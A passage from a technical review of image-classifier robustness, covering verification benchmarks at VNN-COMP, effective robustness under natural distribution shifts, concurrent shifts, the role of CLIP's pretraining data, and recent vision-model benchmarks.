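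In principle, the verifier could allow for the generator's error by proving that the label holds for G(x, z) + d, for every pixel change d up to the size of that error. The proof would then cover every real image within that distance of a generated one. But this would add hundreds or thousands of free inputs to a problem that is already hard with eight. The typical error of Wong and Kolter's generator for CIFAR10-C is also far larger than the pixel changes that classifiers can usually be certified against.

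In 2022, the method was also limited to small classifiers. The largest MNIST classifier in the experiments has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The CIFAR-10 classifiers have two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 units. These are far smaller than the networks that classify CIFAR-10 well, and Wu and colleagues say their method could not handle standard architectures such as ResNet.

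### The benchmark in the verification competition

The Marabou team turned the shear experiment into a VNN-COMP benchmark with 72 cases and an average time limit of five minutes. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 792 inputs for the benchmark's networks. These are the digit's 784 pixels, which stay fixed, and the eight coordinates of z.

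The benchmark is easy for current tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) already lists many cases that the fastest tool proved within five seconds, though other tools failed on some of them. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 72 cases in 2025, with 65 proofs and seven counterexamples. In 2026, six tools did so, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

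The overall winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, still encloses each curved function between straight lines, but it adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound on the final output. If that bound is not tight enough, it splits the problem into smaller ones and works through them on a graphics processor. It can split sigmoids as well as ReLUs. In the earlier example, splitting the input range at 2 would give two smaller problems with the same lower bounds as the refinement and tighter upper bounds. The tool can make this split without first finding a false counterexample.

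A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, settled 61 of the 72 cases. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, argues that a benchmark does little to measure progress once such a simple method solves almost all of it. The shear benchmark is close to that point. The competition reports do not state the radius of its latent balls, so readers cannot tell from a perfect score how much shear the tools can certify. Shear also has a simple formula, so a verifier can describe it without a learned generator.

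Two other benchmarks join a generator to a second network. LinearizeNN uses Katz and colleagues' aircraft controller. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases in 2026. The cGAN benchmark uses generators that draw a car at a requested distance, each joined to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. These combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, compared with less than a million in the shear benchmark, and some contain vision transformers. In 2025, three tools settled all 21 cases, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. In 2026, the best tools settled 20 cases in a new version of the benchmark.

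Both benchmarks vary at most five inputs, and the cGAN cases restrict them to small ranges. More than half of the cGAN cases had a counterexample, a picture whose estimated distance was outside the permitted range around the requested distance. Either the generator drew the car at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it, and the counterexample alone does not show which.

Verifiers have also made progress on larger classifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases on two CIFAR-100 ResNets with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, within 100 seconds per case. However, its developers had trained these networks with an earlier version of its bounds, which makes verification easier, and the benchmark tests pixel perturbations rather than a learned shift. Verifying such a classifier together with a fog generator would combine the difficulties of both.

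A formal certificate also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. On the shear benchmark, the organizers penalized a tool called ACT because seven of its 72 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second overall and settled all 72 cases, was largely written by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in two months. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that others can check.

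## Accuracy on shifts that the perturbation model does not cover

A sign classifier trained on modelled fog will also have to handle glare, dirt on the lens and unfamiliar sign designs. Wong and Kolter provide the most direct evidence on whether such training helps with shifts outside the model. Their classifier's accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points on three corruptions that their learned set left out. But those three are software effects like the 12 in the set, and one of them, Gaussian blur, closely resembles defocus blur, which the set includes. Newly collected photographs are a harder test, because no formula describes how they differ from the training images.

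### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Many were synthetic, such as corruptions and PGD attacks. The natural ones used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2 (a new test set collected by repeating the original process), ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles), and sets of neighbouring video frames.

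A better classifier usually scores higher on every test set, so a high score on shifted images does not by itself mean that the classifier copes well with the shift. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the scores of 78 standard classifiers. It gives the accuracy on shifted images that one would expect from a classifier's accuracy on the original ones. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

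ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on original images)

Suppose classifier A scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the shifted ones, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. If standard classifiers that score 80% on the original images typically score 69% on the shifted ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%, then A's effective robustness is 75 − 69 = 6 points and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. A is more robust, but B is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct labels, because it is more accurate on both sets of images.

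A method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also compare each classifier with the same network trained without the method.

Gains in robustness to synthetic changes rarely came with gains on natural shifts. Among the non-standard classifiers, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Some corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of performance on newly collected datasets than others, but training classifiers on either of these two did not substantially improve their effective robustness on those datasets.

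One exception was a dataset of neighbouring video frames, on which classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. They were still 8.5 points less accurate than comparable networks without that training. Another exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than a comparable network without that training.

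Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One of the best classifiers lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points implied by the trend. Another, trained on 300 million images, had no effective robustness. The number of images alone doesn't seem to matter much, since training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

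These results apply to learned perturbation models only by analogy, because researchers have tested the main learned models on other datasets or on parts of ImageNet. A perturbation model learned from real photographs might transfer better than a software corruption, but nobody seems to have measured its effective robustness.

### Shifts that G cannot express

Training G better would not help with every shift. A perturbation model changes the image but keeps the label, so it cannot represent some shifts. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang et al., 2023) surveys the main kinds.

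Class frequencies can change, which researchers call label shift. Suppose 1% of signs in the training data are stop signs, compared with 10% in a new city. The odds of a stop sign rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If a blurred picture had a 20% probability of showing a stop sign under the old frequencies, it has a 73% probability under the new ones, so the best label changes although the picture is the same. Training on altered images doesn't teach the classifier the new frequencies, but someone who knows them can correct its odds by multiplying them by the same factor.

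A class can also gain a new subpopulation, such as stop signs with a design missing from the training data. G can add snow to the old design but cannot produce the new one. With enough pictures of the new design, one could train a generator to translate old signs into new ones, but labeling those pictures and training the classifier on them would be simpler.

The perturbation model also does not cover concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. If pathologists reclassify a kind of tissue from benign to precancerous, a slide of that tissue needs a new label. A classifier that receives only the slide cannot be right under both definitions.

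A change in the link between background and label is a less clear-cut case. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training data, and the other way round in use. A G that applies one z to the whole population cannot express this shift, because the change of background depends on the animal. Adversarial training can, because it picks a separate z for each image, but it still needs a G that can change the background without changing the animal. Robey's coloured digits met this condition, but a perturbation model of fog would not help.

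### Several shifts at once

Real deployments often combine these problems. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on such combinations. They used five datasets whose images have several labelled attributes. In dSprites, for example, the classifier has to recognize a shape, while the colour, background and size can vary. In the test data, every combination of attributes was equally common. The researchers chose the training images to create three kinds of shift:

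- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with the label, so that nearly all squares are red. They left 1% of counterexamples in the data.
- Low data drift: some values of an attribute are rare.
- Unseen data shift: some values are missing altogether.

Each shift could affect any of three attributes, which gives nine single shifts per dataset, and the researchers added 24 combinations of two or three. Three real datasets, Camelyon17, FMoW and iWildCam, bring the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. Robey and colleagues tested MBDG on Camelyon17 and FMoW.

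Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average. Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and adding another to it barely lowered accuracy. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of the methods, all of which use a small network, ResNet18. "Pretrained" means that training started from a network already trained on ImageNet. AutoAugment applies a fixed mixture of ordinary image transformations. L2D learns to restyle images using a component from StyleGAN. It is the closest of the 26 methods to a learned perturbation model.

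| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real data, from scratch | Real data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

On the controlled data, pretraining adds 19 points to standard training, while L2D adds 4 and AutoAugment 7. Combining pretraining with AutoAugment gives the best result in the table, so their benefits partly add up. L2D had no examples of the test conditions, however, so its result shows the effect of learned variation in general, not the effect of modeling the right shift.

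Jeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentations give the best overall performance on both synthetic and real data. On real data, this holds only with pretraining. When the same network was trained from scratch, all four augmentation methods they tested did 2 to 5 points worse than standard training.

Without further training, seven large pretrained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% accuracy on the controlled data but only 32.2% on the real data. The comparison with the other methods reflects available information as much as robustness, because those methods had labelled examples of each task. A poorly chosen prompt lowered one model's accuracy on dSprites by 37 points. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

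### Have pretrained models already seen the test?

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and its accuracy on many shifted versions of ImageNet was far above the trend for ImageNet classifiers. Kempf and colleagues summarize earlier experiments that traced this advantage mainly to the training data, and only slightly to the captions, the loss function or the number of images. ImageNet contains few sketches, so a test on sketches is a shift for an ImageNet classifier, but it may not be one for CLIP, because a collection of web images contains millions of sketches.

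Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. They then added ImageNet to a version of LAION with about 200 million images and removed the 8.3 million pictures that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. On the ImageNet trend, a model with its ordinary accuracy would score about 14%. Its effective robustness was therefore still about 31 points, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

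Removing a sketch of a dog because it resembles a test image still leaves many other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal were renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned test sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

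| Training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When the training data contains no renditions, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half. This happened at every dataset size from 4 to 57 million images, so there is little reason to think that more photographs alone would close the gap. The researchers conclude that training on web data only makes models appear to generalize to new domains.

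That conclusion is a little too strong for photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on varied photographs does seem to help with new photographs. This too may come from having seen the test conditions, since LAION must contain many objects at odd angles, but nobody has a classifier that could find and remove them all.

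Training on a variety of styles also helps somewhat with styles missing from the training data. In the sketch experiments of Kempf and colleagues, a CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised the score. The gain was a little over 40% of the gain from adding both those styles and sketches of the test classes. The other styles did not help with Quickdraw, a set of very crude drawings, because it has too little in common with them.

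Pretraining data behaves rather like a very large perturbation set. It gives high accuracy on the conditions it contains and a smaller gain on similar ones. The main practical difference is that nobody has to list the conditions in advance.

### Scores of recent models

The strongest image encoders now do well on tests that most classifiers failed in 2020. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without captions, and compares it with its predecessor and with two networks trained on captioned images, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. The last column shows an error score, where lower is better, and the others show accuracy in per cent.

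| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

An early CLIP model scored 31% on ImageNet-A and 44% on ObjectNet without any training on ImageNet. But the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. It is 7.0 to 7.8 points for these four networks and was 7.5 for one of the best classifiers in 2020. Corruptions and natural shifts remain separate problems. SigLIP 2 matches DINOv3 on sketches and ObjectNet, but its corruption error is about 50% higher.

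*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 corruption settings. On MMBench, a general visual question test, the nine models in the main comparison scored 85 to 91% on clean images. Depending on the model, 64 to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one point, but the worst corruption lowered it by 26 to 34 points. The largest losses came from simple operations such as enlarging or warping the image. How bad an image looks is a poor predictor of the loss. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. These operations have formulas, so a developer who knew about the weakness could train against it directly.

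Accuracy in rendered weather imperfectly predicts accuracy in real weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about artificially corrupted videos and about driving videos filmed at night or in real rain, snow or fog. The 23 open-weight models lost 8 to 11 points under the artificial corruptions. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on corrupted videos rose from 56.0% for the smallest model to 80.3% for the largest, but the loss shrank only from 10.4 to 7.9 points. As in 2020, better models were mostly more accurate on all the tests. GPT-6 Luna, a proprietary model that ranked third in its group on the real videos, scored 84.7% in real rain and 79.8% in real snow.

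The ranking of the models also changed. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 in artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, but lost to it in all four real conditions. Some of this reversal may be due to the different footage and questions in the real and artificial sets rather than the weather.

Synthetic corruptions can still help find the images a classifier is likely to get wrong, even if they rank models badly. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers on images rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they ranked the images by the probability it gave the correct class under synthetic corruptions. Testing only the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. When they ranked images by the classifier's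 confidence on clean images instead, testing the same share found 58% and 36%. A developer could use a perturbation model in the same way to decide which real tests to run first.

### Choosing between a perturbation model and pretraining

A perturbation model needs far less data (600,000 pairs in Wong and Kolter's largest experiment), but the data has to show the kind of change the network will face. Training even a small CLIP model on 57 million images takes several days on four or eight data-centre processors, and DINOv3 is far larger. Few developers have to do this training, since they can download a pretrained network and adapt it. They still have to run it on every image, which could rule out a network with 7 billion parameters for a camera in a car. A perturbation model used only in training adds no computation when the network runs.

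The targeted approach does better on specialized images. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, none of the large models that Jeon and colleagues tested without further training exceeded 68% accuracy, and several were close to the 50% expected from guessing. MBDG reached 94.8%, but it was trained on labelled slides, so the comparison mainly shows that training on web images is a poor substitute for training on slides.

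If a developer cannot specify the likely shifts, pretraining is the better choice, because a perturbation model of the wrong change offers little beyond ordinary augmentation. However, pretraining does not certify robustness, and high accuracy on several shifted test sets does not guarantee high accuracy on another. A certificate requires a defined set of changes, which a collection of web images does not provide.

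Randomized smoothing could use a large pretrained network as the base classifier and G to define the certified set. The proof would still cover only what G can produce, and latent smoothing would still have its problem with images that have already changed. Formal verification of such a network is a long way off, because the largest networks in the generator benchmarks at VNN-COMP have about a hundredth as many parameters as DINOv3.

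Combining the two in training also looks promising. He and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on their artificially corrupted videos, and its accuracy on the real ones rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. Part of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. Fine-tuning a model on the clean versions of the same videos would test this. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that six large image encoders from OpenAI and Meta were generally sensitive to everyday edits such as compression and contrast changes. Fine-tuning made the encoders more robust without making them less useful for other tasks.

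Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained network less accurate on new data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that standard fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on new target datasets, and that a method designed to prevent this recovered only part of the loss. Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained network on modelled fog should therefore test it again on conditions other than fog.

The most informative comparison would be to fine-tune one large pretrained network with and without a perturbation model learned from real examples of a shift, then measure effective robustness on natural shifts that the perturbation model does not cover. No published study seems to have done this. Jeon and colleagues' experiments with L2D come closest, but they used a small network and no examples of the shift.
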